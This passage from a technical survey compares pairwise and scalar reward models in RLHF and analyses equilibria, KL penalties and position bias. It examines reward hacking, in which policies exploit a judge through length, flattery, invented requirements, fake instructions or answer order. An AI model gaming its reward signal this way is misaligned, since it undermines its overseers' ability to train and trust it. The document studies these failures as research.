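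It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite evidence of intransitive human choices and argue that cycles are especially likely when a dataset combines the preferences of different groups. They also suggest that the typical accuracy of Bradley–Terry reward models, around 70%, reflects the difficulty of fitting human preferences with a scalar. That figure is weak evidence, because people disagree about many pairs, which limits the accuracy of any model. A pairwise model can also produce cycles by mistake, even when the preferences it learned from have none.

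### Accuracy after training on the same comparisons

Ye and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same starting network on the same data. They tested both on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right.

| Starting model | Form | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
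|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Bradley–Terry | 95.0 | 40.8 | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| Gemma-2B | Pairwise | 96.0 | 40.5 | 82.8 | 80.7 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Bradley–Terry | 99.4 | 65.0 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B | Pairwise | 98.9 | 65.2 | 89.5 | 94.8 |

The gain on reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, is large. For the bigger model, accuracy rises from 87.8% with the Bradley–Terry model to 94.8% with the pairwise model, even though Ye and colleagues tuned the training settings mainly for the former and reused most of them for the latter. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gain, from 86.4% to 94.7%, for an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model. The two papers share several authors and use similar methods, so this is closer to a repetition than to an independent confirmation.

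The gain plausibly arises because two solutions to the same problem often agree up to some step and then diverge. A model that reads both can concentrate on that step, whereas it would have to check every step of a single solution.

But the two models differ in more than the number of answers they read. For their scalar reward model, Dong and colleagues replaced the network's last layer with a new one that outputs a single number. Their pairwise model kept the original layer and learned to produce the letter A or B, and the probabilities of those two letters give P(y ≻ y'). Some of the gain may therefore come from the pairwise model's direct use of its ability to predict text. Testing a scalar model that expressed its score in words would help separate this effect from the benefit of seeing both answers.

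The other columns matter more for reward hacking, because the exploits in the experiments described earlier were long answers, lists, self-praise and invented requirements. The pairwise models have no clear advantage on either chat category. On Chat Hard, where the pairs are meant to be hard to tell apart, the two forms differ by 0.3 points or less.

Pairwise models can learn the same shortcuts as scalar ones. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) chose a pairwise model for its reported accuracy, but found that it could not learn from their training data to separate quality from features such as length and formatting. If 80% of the preferred answers in a dataset are longer, a model can be right 80% of the time by always choosing the longer answer. When the researchers added training pairs designed to break such links, the model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. If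 anything, a difference in length is easier to detect when the model reads both answers together.

Like Munos and colleagues, Ye and colleagues expect an oracle to be accurate only close to its training data. They warn that a policy trained to equilibrium against a learned preference model will exploit the model's unreliable estimates, and they do not present higher accuracy as protection against this.

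### Clustered scores and the Pref-GRPO argument

The argument for comparisons that deals most directly with reward hacking comes from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, using GRPO and several scalar reward models. With UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. With HPSv2, the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160.

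Wang and colleagues blame the way GRPO rescales rewards. The eight images for one prompt look similar, so their scores lie close together and have a small standard deviation σ. GRPO divides by σ to compute the rescaled reward, called the advantage, which determines how strongly the update encourages or discourages each image. When σ is very small, this turns a negligible difference in scores into a full-sized update, so the policy fits noise and small biases in the reward model. They call this an "illusory advantage". To fix it, they compare every pair of images and use each image's win rate as its reward. Win rates spread out between 0 and 1, which makes σ larger.

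This explanation is incomplete, because the method also divides the win rates by their standard deviation. Suppose four answers have scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. Their normalized advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the higher score wins each comparison, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their normalized advantages are the same four numbers. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the wider spread of the win rates.

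The two rewards do differ when the scores are unevenly spaced. Here the fourth answer's score is 3.20 instead of 3.03:

| Answer | Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | −0.70 | 0 | −1.34 |
| B | 3.01 | −0.58 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| C | 3.02 | −0.45 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| D | 3.20 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.34 |

Win rates reduce the advantage of D, so one extreme score has less influence on the update. With eight answers, a lone outlier can reach an advantage of 2.65 under scores, but the top answer gets only 1.53 under win rates if the verdicts rank the answers without ties or cycles. However, win rates make the problem of tiny gaps worse. The scores of A and B differ by a hundredth of a point, yet win rates make the gap between them more than seven times as large. Training on the scores would make C less likely, while training on the win rates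 would make it more likely.

In an ablation, Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward as the judge but converted its scores to win rates by comparing every pair of scores in a group. The drift towards dark images became much weaker. Since the judge was the same, this is good evidence that the form of the reward affects reward hacking. Win rates may have helped by limiting outliers, so that an unusually dark image could no longer earn an unusually large advantage. But UnifiedReward still ranked the images in the same order, so any dark image with a higher score still won, and the drift may only have slowed.

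The benchmark scores improved much less than the appearance of the images. UniGenBench and GenEval both measure how well images match their prompts.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

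Converting the scores accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84-point improvement on UniGenBench. The other 5.14 points came with a switch to a related judge, UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons before giving a verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that whether and how a judge had learned to reason mattered far more than whether it scored answers or compared them, and the same may be true here.

These results may not carry over to text. Darkness and saturation can increase gradually, so extreme images can get extreme scores. Many exploits in text, such as an invented rule that justifies a refusal, are either present or absent. Limiting outliers does little against an exploit that appears in most answers.

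### What a hard verdict does to a small preference

A judge can report a preference as a probability or just as a verdict. Suppose it slightly prefers answers that open with a compliment, choosing them with probability 0.52. If the training algorithm uses the probability, such an answer gains 0.02 over an even match. If the algorithm counts a win whenever the probability exceeds 1/2, the answer wins every time. Wang and colleagues count wins this way. A verdict drawn at random with probability 0.52 would instead be noisy but correct on average.

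A tiny preference stays tiny only if the algorithm uses probabilities and does not divide by σ. For small gaps the logistic function is almost a straight line, so win rates computed from Bradley–Terry probabilities are nearly proportional to the scores. Dividing by σ then gives nearly the same advantages as using the scores themselves. SPPO's update meets both conditions, while the pairwise experiment of Liu, Yu and colleagues met neither because it combined verdicts with GRPO.

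Another option is to ignore close calls. In *ReinDriveGen*, which trains a model to generate driving videos, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) accept the argument about clustered scores but count a win only when the preference probability is above 0.85, so neither video gets credit in a near-tie. This filters out weak preferences, but not those where the judge is confident and wrong.

Close calls are common for prompted LLM judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of good answers and had each model compare every pair 50 times and score every answer 50 times. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between the two answers' mean scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges usually chose a winner when asked, despite the small gaps, but on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. Some of this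 instability may come from the order of the answers, which varied at random. The study is small. Yagubyan also chose the pairs to be close, so the share of minority verdicts would be lower for answers that differ clearly in quality.

This kind of instability mostly adds noise, which repeated comparisons can reduce. On average, a majority vote needed 11 comparisons to match the verdict of all 50 with 95% probability. At that rate, comparing every pair in a group of eight answers would take 308 comparisons per prompt instead of 28.

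### Irrelevant differences

A judge's consistent preference for an irrelevant feature is more dangerous than noise. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether scoring and comparing differ in how prone they are to such preferences. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, and recorded which answer an LLM judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked the judge again. The rewritten answer overtook the other in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two and in about 9% when it scored them separately. The four judges had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones were not consistently harder to sway.

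In a second test, both answers followed all the formatting instructions in the prompt, and one also had an irrelevant feature of this kind. The judges were told to assess only how well each answer followed the instructions, so the correct result was a tie. When they scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85 to 93% of cases. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of cases, even though they were allowed to and the researchers combined the results from both orders of the answers.

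The second test is more convincing. In the first, a rewrite might have corrected real faults, which would justify a change of preference. The second test avoids this problem because string-based checks had confirmed that the answers followed the instructions. However, scores could also look stable because they are insensitive. A judge that gave every answer five out of seven would never change its preference, but it would be useless. The second test provides little evidence of how well the scores would detect a real difference.

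Still, the choice between scoring and comparing matters for training. If all the answers in a group get the same score, GRPO has nothing to reinforce, which is the right outcome when they are equally good. A pairwise judge that almost never declares a tie will pick winners in the same group, and if it picks the more assertive answers, the policy will learn to be assertive.

### What pairwise losses can and cannot improve

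A model that reads one answer at a time can still gain some of the benefit of comparison. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two training methods on data in which every answer already has a numerical reward. One method fits a scoring function to the rewards themselves, and the other fits it to the differences between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both methods produce a scalar reward model, so the results do not directly test oracles that read two answers.

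Lee and colleagues assume that a reward is the sum of a part that the scoring function can learn and a shift that depends only on the prompt. For example, a rater may give lower marks to every answer to a hard question. The shift doesn't affect which answer is better, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another for the same prompt. They prove that, with a finite set of scoring functions, the error bound for fitting raw rewards contains a term for the mismatch between those functions and the rewards. This term does not shrink with more data, and it is absent from the bound for fitting differences. They also construct a case in which fitting raw rewards leads to bad choices while fitting differences finds the best answer, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of prompts grows.

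For linear scoring functions, neither method is always better. Taking differences removes the bias caused by the shift but also discards information. If nearly all the answers to a prompt are alike in the feature that matters, few pairs differ in that feature, and estimates based on differences become noisy. In simulations with no shift and few informative pairs, fitting raw rewards led to better choices, but as the shift grew, fitting differences did better.

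Lee and colleagues then fitted linear scoring functions to a language model's internal representations of its answers, using rewards from three existing reward models. With 64 or more labelled answers per prompt, fitting the differences between answers worked better than fitting individual scores for all three reward models. At 512 answers per prompt, it reduced regret (the reward lost by not choosing the best answer) by 9.7 to 24.0%. Human preference datasets seldom have close to that many labels per prompt.

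Comparing two answers cancels any shift in score that they share, but this advantage gives little reason to prefer a pairwise oracle. A Bradley–Terry reward model also learns from differences between answers. Even a judge that scores answers out of ten has this advantage when used with GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean score removes the shared shift.

### When each signal is more accurate

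A comparison draws the judge's attention to whatever differs between two answers. This helps when the difference is a wrong step in a calculation, which is consistent with the results on reasoning. If the answers are equally good and differ only in tone, the comparison gives the judge a reason to prefer one when it should not. Scoring answers separately is therefore safer when they are similar in quality, provided the scale is fine enough to register the differences that matter. The case for a pairwise model is stronger where correctness can be checked side by side, or where people's preferences are cyclic and there are enough labels to establish this.

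Self-play tends to produce the less favorable case, because it compares answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt, and these are often close in quality. They probably become closer as training goes on, because the policy stops making the mistakes that separated good answers from bad ones. More of the verdicts then depend on style, and this change will not show up on a benchmark that pairs a good answer with a clearly worse one. Pairwise models' accuracy on RewardBench is therefore most relevant at the start of training, before the policy has had much chance to exploit the oracle.

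## What does a Nash equilibrium do with the oracle's mistakes?

A Nash equilibrium inherits the oracle's mistakes. If the oracle wrongly prefers one kind of answer to all others, the equilibrium policy gives that kind of answer every time. The game limits an exploit only if the oracle prefers some other answer to it, and that answer need not be good. Small errors are less of a problem, because the equilibrium policy's true win rate against any other policy can't fall below 50% by more than the oracle's largest error.

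### A guarantee for small errors

Let P be the true preferences and P̂ the oracle's, and suppose the two differ by at most ε on every pair of answers. Let π̂ be an equilibrium under the oracle, which means that P̂(π̂ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π. A win rate is an average over pairs of answers, so it also changes by at most ε when P replaces P̂. Therefore

P(π̂ ≻ π) ≥ P̂(π̂ ≻ π) − ε ≥ 1/2 − ε.

If ε is 0.03, no policy truly beats the trained one more than 53% of the time. This bound can't be improved. Suppose there are only two answers, h and a, and people choose h over a 47% of the time, but the oracle's estimate is just above 50%. The equilibrium policy then always gives h, even though people prefer a 53% of the time.

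With a KL penalty, the same steps give

P(π̂ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 − ε − β·[KL(π, π_ref) − KL(π̂, π_ref)],

so a rival that lies further from the reference policy than π̂ does may win by a larger margin.

The proof holds if, against any one rival answer, the oracle overrates the trained policy's answers by at most ε on average. This is a slightly weaker condition than accuracy on every pair. But training selected those answers because the oracle rated them highly, so they are the ones the oracle is most likely to overrate.

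The guarantee is very weak for a serious exploit. If people would choose the exploit over an honest answer only 10% of the time but the oracle prefers the exploit, then ε is more than 0.4, and the guaranteed win rate is below 10%.

### Why accuracy on every pair is out of reach

A small average error can hide a very large one on rare pairs, as with the judge that was right on 90% of test pairs. Suppose an exploit appears in one of every 10,000 answers. A model that is completely wrong about pairs containing it and exactly right about all others has a root-mean-square error of only 0.014, but its equilibrium is still the exploit. More labels help little, because they seldom cover such answers.

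Research on learning games from a fixed dataset shows which pairs the data must cover. It applies here because an oracle is usually trained on a fixed set of comparisons, however many new answers the policy later produces. With a scalar reward, a suitably cautious method can do about as well as a good policy if the data cover that policy. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) shows that in a two-player game, the data must also cover every rival that could play against the equilibrium policy.

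Suppose, for example, that the data contain only answers a and b, in equal numbers, and the two are evenly matched. A third answer, c, never appears. If a beats c 75% of the time and c always beats b, then always giving a is an equilibrium. If b beats c 75% of the time and c always beats a, then always giving b is an equilibrium. The data cover an equilibrium in both cases, but they are the same data, so the learner can't tell which case holds. Whatever policy it picks, in one of the two cases some answer beats that policy at least 58% of the time.

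*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that this difficulty remains even when preferences obey the usual identity P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1. For any learning method and any amount of data, there is a case in which the data cover an equilibrium well but some rival beats the learned policy at least about 53% of the time on average. The paper also gives a method that works without full coverage, provided that for every policy, the data cover some rival that does nearly as well against it as the best possible rival.

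*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) calls the standard condition circular, because one must already know the equilibrium to check whether the data are sufficient to find it. The condition is also very hard to meet for language models. *REBEL* (2024) relates it to the largest ratio between the probability a policy could assign to an answer and that answer's probability in the data. For the exploit that appears once in 10,000 answers, this ratio is 10,000.

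A KL penalty limits how far the oracle's errors can move the equilibrium. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) compares the equilibrium under a learned oracle with the true one when both games have a penalty of weight β. Let E be the oracle's largest error in any answer's win rate against the true equilibrium policy. For a preference game, the paper's result implies that the oracle's errors shift at most E/(2β) of the total probability from some answers to others. Errors in comparing two answers that the true equilibrium rarely gives therefore do almost no harm. The errors that matter make a bad answer appear to beat good ones.

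This bound depends strongly on β. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.02 could move up to 10% of the probability, and an error of 0.2 could move all of it. Zhang and colleagues also show that with n comparisons, the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n of earlier proofs. But their bound grows with 1/β + 1/β³, so halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 requires about eight times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

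### An exploit that beats everything

When the oracle's errors are large, these bounds allow almost any outcome, so small worked examples are useful. The five games below are invented. Each has one prompt and either a few possible answers or answers that differ only in length.

In the simplest game, there is no KL penalty, and the oracle is a Bradley–Terry model that gives an exploit a reward of 1.2, an honest answer 1.0 and a vague answer 0. The exploit beats the honest answer about 55% of the time and the vague one about 77%. Any policy that sometimes gives another answer loses to one that always gives the exploit, so always giving the exploit is the only equilibrium. Maximizing the reward leads to the same policy, as Swamy and colleagues noted for all preferences that a single reward explains.

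Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if one answer beats every other answer more than half the time, by however small a margin, then the unique equilibrium is to always give that answer. In one of their examples, an answer beats three others with probabilities of only 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, and the equilibrium is still to give it every time, even though the other three form a cycle.

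This insensitivity to margins can make the equilibrium worse than reward maximization. Liu, Long and colleagues describe five raters who rank three answers from best to worst. Two raters rank them y₁, y₂, y₃, and the other three rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. Answer y₃ is the equilibrium because it beats each of the others 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the same comparisons scores y₁ highest, because y₁ always beats y₂ and loses only narrowly to y₃. They count this against reward models, since a majority prefers y₃ to either alternative. But if the votes came from a faulty oracle and y₃ were an exploit that won narrowly, the reward model would be the safer choice.

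### What a bounded payoff does

A KL penalty changes the outcome, because the policy has to pay for moving towards the exploit. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, a paper about games in which the players also care about risk, give the standard formula for the regularized equilibrium π*:

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + P(y ≻ π*)/β + constant.

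The second game has an ordinary answer a and an exploit h, which the oracle prefers to a with probability w. If the policy gives h a share p of the time, their win rates against it are

P(h ≻ π) = p/2 + (1 − p)w,

P(a ≻ π) = p(1 − w) + (1 − p)/2.

The difference is w − 1/2 for any p, so the equilibrium raises the log-odds of the exploit by (w − 1/2)/β. Suppose w = 1 and the reference policy gives the exploit once in 10,000 answers. At β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the exploit reaches about 1.5% of answers. At β = 0.05, the factor is e¹⁰, and the exploit reaches 69%.

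With a scalar Bradley–Terry reward, the difference in reward between h and a is logit(w) = log(w/(1 − w)), so the log-odds rise by logit(w)/β, which grows without limit as w approaches 1. With w = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the exploit would already make up more than 99.99% of answers, compared with 0.5% when the payoff is the win rate.

That comparison is unfair to the scalar reward, because the same β has a different effect in each method. When w is close to 1/2, logit(w) is about 4(w − 1/2), so the scalar method needs a β four times as large to treat weak preferences the same way. The table makes this adjustment and shows the exploit's final share, again starting from one answer in 10,000.

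| Oracle's preference for the exploit (w) | Win rate as payoff, β = 0.1 | Scalar reward, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.99 | 1.3% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 99.97% |

The bounded payoff protects against a rare exploit that the oracle prefers with high confidence. This is the best theoretical argument that training on preferences limits reward hacking.

The protection comes from the limit on the payoff, however, rather than from the game. If the opponent is a fixed policy that always gives a, the win rates of h and a still differ by w − 1/2, and the exploit ends up with the same share. IPO, which Wu and colleagues found had exploited PairRM, was designed for such a fixed opponent. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes IPO's objective as the probability of beating a fixed policy, minus a KL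 penalty. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out a general formula in which the payoff is some increasing function of P(y ≻ y'). The formula gives RLHF and DPO if the function is the logit, and IPO if the payoff is the probability itself, which is limited because a probability can't exceed 1.

The inventors of IPO proposed it for much the same reason. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), they argued that DPO in effect ignores the KL penalty when preferences are nearly deterministic. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that they also showed this overfitting in a small synthetic experiment, in which IPO avoided it. But the cap applies to the exact solution, which training only approximates. The 2023 paper objects that IPO's loss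 function controls the ratio between the probabilities of two answers without keeping either probability close to its reference value. With too few comparisons, many policies minimize the loss equally well, some of them far from the reference policy.

The cap also weakens as the penalty β gets smaller. An exploit that always wins reaches half of all answers when β = 1/(2·log(1/p₀)), where p₀ is its initial share. This is β ≈ 0.054 for an initial share of one in 10,000 and β ≈ 0.024 for one in a billion, so a moderately smaller β is enough to bring out exploits that no test would have sampled. If β is zero, as in the pairwise experiment with the non-reasoning judge, there is no cap.

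### An exploit that loses to something

The third game, which has no KL penalty, shows what an adaptive opponent can add. The oracle prefers the exploit h to a good answer a with probability 0.9, a third answer b to h with probability 0.6, and a to b with probability 0.6.

A policy that trains against a fixed opponent that always gives a has win rates of 0.9 for h, 0.5 for a and 0.4 for b. It therefore learns to give h every time. That can't be an equilibrium, because b beats h. In a cycle of three, each answer's equilibrium share is proportional to the margin by which one of the other two beats the other. The margins over 1/2 are 0.4 for h over a, 0.1 for b over h and 0.1 for a over b, which gives

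h: 0.1/0.6 = 1/6, a: 0.1/0.6 = 1/6, b: 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

The share of the exploit, h, falls from 100% to a sixth, but most of the difference goes to b rather than the good answer, a. Suppose the oracle is wrong only about h and a, and people really choose a over h 90% of the time. By people's real preferences, the equilibrium policy then avoids most of the damage but still loses to a about 63% of the time, compared with 90% for the policy trained against a fixed opponent.

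This protection depends on a single comparison. If the oracle preferred b to h with probability 0.501, the exploit would get about 20% of the probability in the equilibrium. At 0.499, the exploit would beat both other answers and get all of it. A KL penalty smooths out this jump. At β = 0.1, the bound from Zhang and colleagues implies that this change in the oracle moves at most 1% of the probability.

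In general, the game restrains an exploit only if the oracle prefers some other available response over it. A policy that always gave that response would then beat one that always used the exploit, so the exploit can't be the whole equilibrium. Without such a response, the exploit beats every alternative and is the whole equilibrium.

The word "available" matters because training can only reward answers that the policy produces. Suppose the policy at first gives answer *a* almost every time, answer *b* once in 100 and the exploit once in 10,000. While *a* is still common, *b* loses to it and becomes rarer. Under the textbook self-play update, the ratio of *b* to *a* falls about tenfold by the time the exploit is as common as *a*. Once the exploit dominates, *b* gains on it only a quarter as fast as the exploit gained on *a*. With eight samples per prompt, training may hardly ever produce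 *b* when it is needed, and a run that stops early will end with the exploit.

### Exploits that beat each other

The best response to an exploit can be another exploit. The fourth game has three exploits, each of which beats the next in a cycle with probability 0.6 and beats the honest answer with probability 0.51. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy gives each exploit a third of the time and never gives the honest answer. The honest answer would win 49% of its comparisons against this mixture, but the equilibrium excludes any answer that wins less than 50%.

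Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, for oracles without ties, an equilibrium uses only answers from the smallest group in which every member beats every answer outside the group. If that group consists of exploits, the equilibrium excludes the honest answer, even if that answer loses to them only narrowly.

An honest answer can also disappear from the equilibrium even though the oracle prefers it to one of the exploits. In another of the paper's examples, four answers form a cycle in which every win has probability 2/3, and the only equilibrium uses three of them a third of the time each. The fourth, which could be the honest answer, beats one of those three but loses to the other two. Its average win rate against the mixture is therefore 4/9, and an answer needs at least 1/2 to get a share.

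A KL penalty limits how much the exploits gain on the honest answer, which the game alone could not do. If the reference policy gives all three exploits equally often, together they act like the single exploit of the second game, with w = 0.51. At β = 0.1, their combined odds against the honest answer rise by only about 10%.

These results affect how to interpret a policy that gives varied answers. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, an equilibrium has to mix several answers if and only if no answer beats all the others, which means the preferences contain a cycle. They see this as an advantage of the game-based approach, because a mixture can preserve minority preferences that a reward maximizer would discard. That is reasonable if the oracle is accurate and the cycle comes from real disagreement between people, but if the cycle comes from the oracle's mistakes, the mixture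 only preserves different ways to exploit the oracle.

They also argue that the equilibrium should normally be a mixture. In their model, a fixed number of raters each rank n answers at random. Better answers are more likely to rank high, but there is a limit on how much better one answer can be than another. As n grows, the probability that some answer beats all the others approaches 0. With three raters, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The probability that the preferences contain a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast.

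The theorem concerns independent raters whose random differences prevent any one answer from winning every comparison. An exploit takes advantage of a systematic error in a single oracle, so the theorem doesn't imply that some other answer will almost always beat it. If a judge falls for fake instructions, for example, an answer that contains them may beat every answer that doesn't, however many of those there are.

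### Opponents that stay fixed and opponents that move

The fifth game shows a disadvantage of an adaptive opponent. The oracle always picks the longer answer, and there is no KL penalty. If the fixed opponent writes 200 words, an answer of 201 words wins every time. An answer of 2,000 words does no better, so training stops favoring longer answers once the opponent loses every comparison. In self-play, the opponent's answers get longer too. When every answer has 201 words, one with 202 wins, and this continues until every answer has the maximum length, which is the only equilibrium.

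A KL penalty slows this escalation but doesn't remove the difference. Rank the reference policy's answers by length, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest. Against the reference policy, an answer at position u wins with probability u, so the best policy weights it by e^(u/β). In self-play, the answer wins with probability F(u), the share of the trained policy's own answers that are shorter, so the weight is e^(F(u)/β). Solving for F gives

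F(u) = −β·log(1 − u(1 − e^(−1/β))).

The table shows where the trained policy's median answer would fall among the reference policy's answers, as a percentile of length.

| KL weight β | Trained against the reference policy | Self-play equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| 0.1 | 93.1 | 99.3 |
| 0.05 | 96.5 | 99.995 |

The choice of opponent hardly matters when the penalty is strong, but with a weak penalty, self-play moves the policy much further into the tail, where the oracle has probably seen very few examples.

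*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proves a more general result of this kind. If self-play starts from the reference policy and solves each step exactly, the first step is ordinary reward maximization, with each answer's average preference over the reference policy's answers as its reward. The part of the preferences that a single score per answer can't express affects the policy from the second step on. When that part is small relative to the KL penalty, the equilibrium is close to the reward-maximizing policy, and two steps capture most of the difference between them. The length judge has no cycles, but its all-or-nothing verdicts are far from what a difference between scores would give, which is why the two columns diverge as β falls.

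With a fixed opponent, the result depends on which opponent the developer chose. In the third game, an opponent that always gives answer a leads to the exploit, while one that always gives answer b leads to the good answer. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any opponent chosen in advance, there are preferences under which some answer beats all the others but IPO fails to make it the most likely. A suitable opponent exists for each set of preferences, but choosing it requires some knowledge of those preferences.

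Many training pipelines also periodically replace the reference policy with a newer version of the model. Chen and colleagues study a reference that blends the original one with the current policy, where α is the weight of the current policy. If training converges, the effective KL penalty is β(1 − α). In the second game, with w = 1 and β = 0.1, setting α to one half therefore raises the exploit's share from 1.5% to 69%. If α is 1, as in SPPO's basic update, each round's reference is the previous policy, and nothing keeps the policy near its starting point. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy then collapses onto the top-ranked answer if the preferences form a consistent ranking and are stronger between answers further apart in it.

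When preferences are cyclic, training may instead never settle. Consider the cycle from the example of the three types of rater, with win probabilities of 2/3, and suppose that the reference is fixed and the opponent is identical to the current policy. The conditions of Chen and colleagues then imply that the policy circles around the equilibrium when β is below about 0.096 and is guaranteed to converge when β is above about 0.144. If the reference is always the previous policy, the equilibrium is unstable for any β. An exploit in such a cycle could dominate one checkpoint and be rare in the next, so how bad the final policy is would depend partly on when training stops.

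They also simulated these dynamics on small preference tables derived from human ratings of four answers per prompt. On the cyclic tables, oscillation became stronger as the KL penalty weakened or the reference followed the policy more closely. Only 118 of the 5,042 tables were cyclic. Even that count is weak evidence of how common cycles are in practice, because they decided each comparison by a randomly chosen quality, such as one of the rated aspects of helpfulness, and this can create cycles by itself.

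Training against a blended opponent, as Nash-MD does, may work better than pure self-play or training against the reference alone. Munos and colleagues compared the three approaches with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The Nash-MD policy whose opponent had a weight of 0.125 on the reference beat the self-play policy in 59% of comparisons and the policy trained only against the reference in 84%. They did not tune the methods separately and warn against treating the results as a ranking. A blend can also stop the circling, but the policy then converges to the same regularized equilibrium, so an exploit with a large share in that equilibrium will also have a large share in the trained policy.

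## Can a policy exploit the order in which answers are shown?

A policy can exploit the order if its answers always appear in the same position and the judge's bias towards that position depends on what the answer contains. Randomizing the order or judging each pair in both orders removes most of the incentive, and several recent training methods do one or the other. However, an exploit that works in only one position keeps half its effect under either remedy. No known training run demonstrates that position bias changed the policy, although one may well exist.

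### Splitting a verdict into preference and position

Let J(a,b) be the probability that the judge picks a when it reads a first and b second. Two quantities then describe the pair:

order-free preference for a: p = ½[J(a,b) + 1 − J(b,a)]

position bias: c = ½[J(a,b) + J(b,a) − 1].

Let p be answer a's average chance of beating answer b over the two orders, and let c be the gain in an answer's chance of winning from coming first, relative to that average. If the judge favors second place, c is negative. Answer a wins with probability p + c when it comes first and p − c when it comes second. Write J(a,b) for the probability that a wins when it is shown before b. If J(a,b) = 0.8 and J(b,a) = 0.6, then p = 0.6 and c = 0.2. This judge prefers a on average, but whichever answer comes first wins more often than not.

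The preference game does not allow for c, because it assumes that the two probabilities for a pair add up to 1. In the example, J(a,b) and J(b,a) add up to 1.4. With a constant bias of 0.2, a policy whose answers are shown first beats an identical copy of itself 70% of the time. One player still gains what the other loses, but the game is no longer symmetric, and the best policy for the player whose answers are shown first may not be best for the other. Replacing J with p restores the symmetry, because the order-free preferences for a and for b always add up to 1.

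### Always first, random order or both orders

When training uses a fixed opponent, the code can easily end up putting the policy's answer first in the judge's prompt every time. The policy then trains on p + c, where p is the judge's order-free preference for the answer and c is the bias from showing it first. If c is the same for every answer, the win rate is too high but the ranking of the answers is correct, and an algorithm such as GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's mean. But with hard verdicts, where the judge only picks a winner, a bias of 0.2 makes any answer with p above 0.3 win every comparison, so training can't distinguish an answer at 0.35 from one at 0.65.

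Position bias is most harmful when its size depends on an answer's content. Suppose an honest answer beats the opponent 55% of the time averaged over both orders, and appearing first adds 5 percentage points. An exploit wins only 45% of the time on average, but appearing first adds 25 points. If the policy's answer always comes first, the honest answer wins 60% of the time and the exploit wins 70%, so training favors the exploit even though the judge prefers the honest answer when order is averaged out. The invented requirements that one policy wrote to make its rival look worse might work this way, if they affect the judge most when it reads them before the other answer.

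Randomizing the order removes the bias on average but leaves noise. In the extreme case, a judge that always picks the first answer shown compares eight equally good answers with each other. Each answer's win rate is then the share of heads in seven coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 0.19. GRPO divides by the spread of the win rates, so it turns this noise into full-sized updates. These cancel out over many prompts, but they slow learning. The noise is worse if the code always puts the earlier sample first. The first sample then wins all seven of its comparisons and the last wins none, so the standard deviation is 0.33.

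Asking the judge about each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts cancels the bias within that pair. In the extreme case, every answer gets a win rate of exactly 1/2 and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. This takes 56 judge calls for eight answers instead of 28. Using each order once also gives a lower variance than making the same number of calls in random order. In the running example, the average of two verdicts has a variance of 0.10 if the judge sees each order once and 0.12 if each order is random. *ArenaRL* (2026), a method for training agents on open-ended tasks, has the judge score both candidates in each order.

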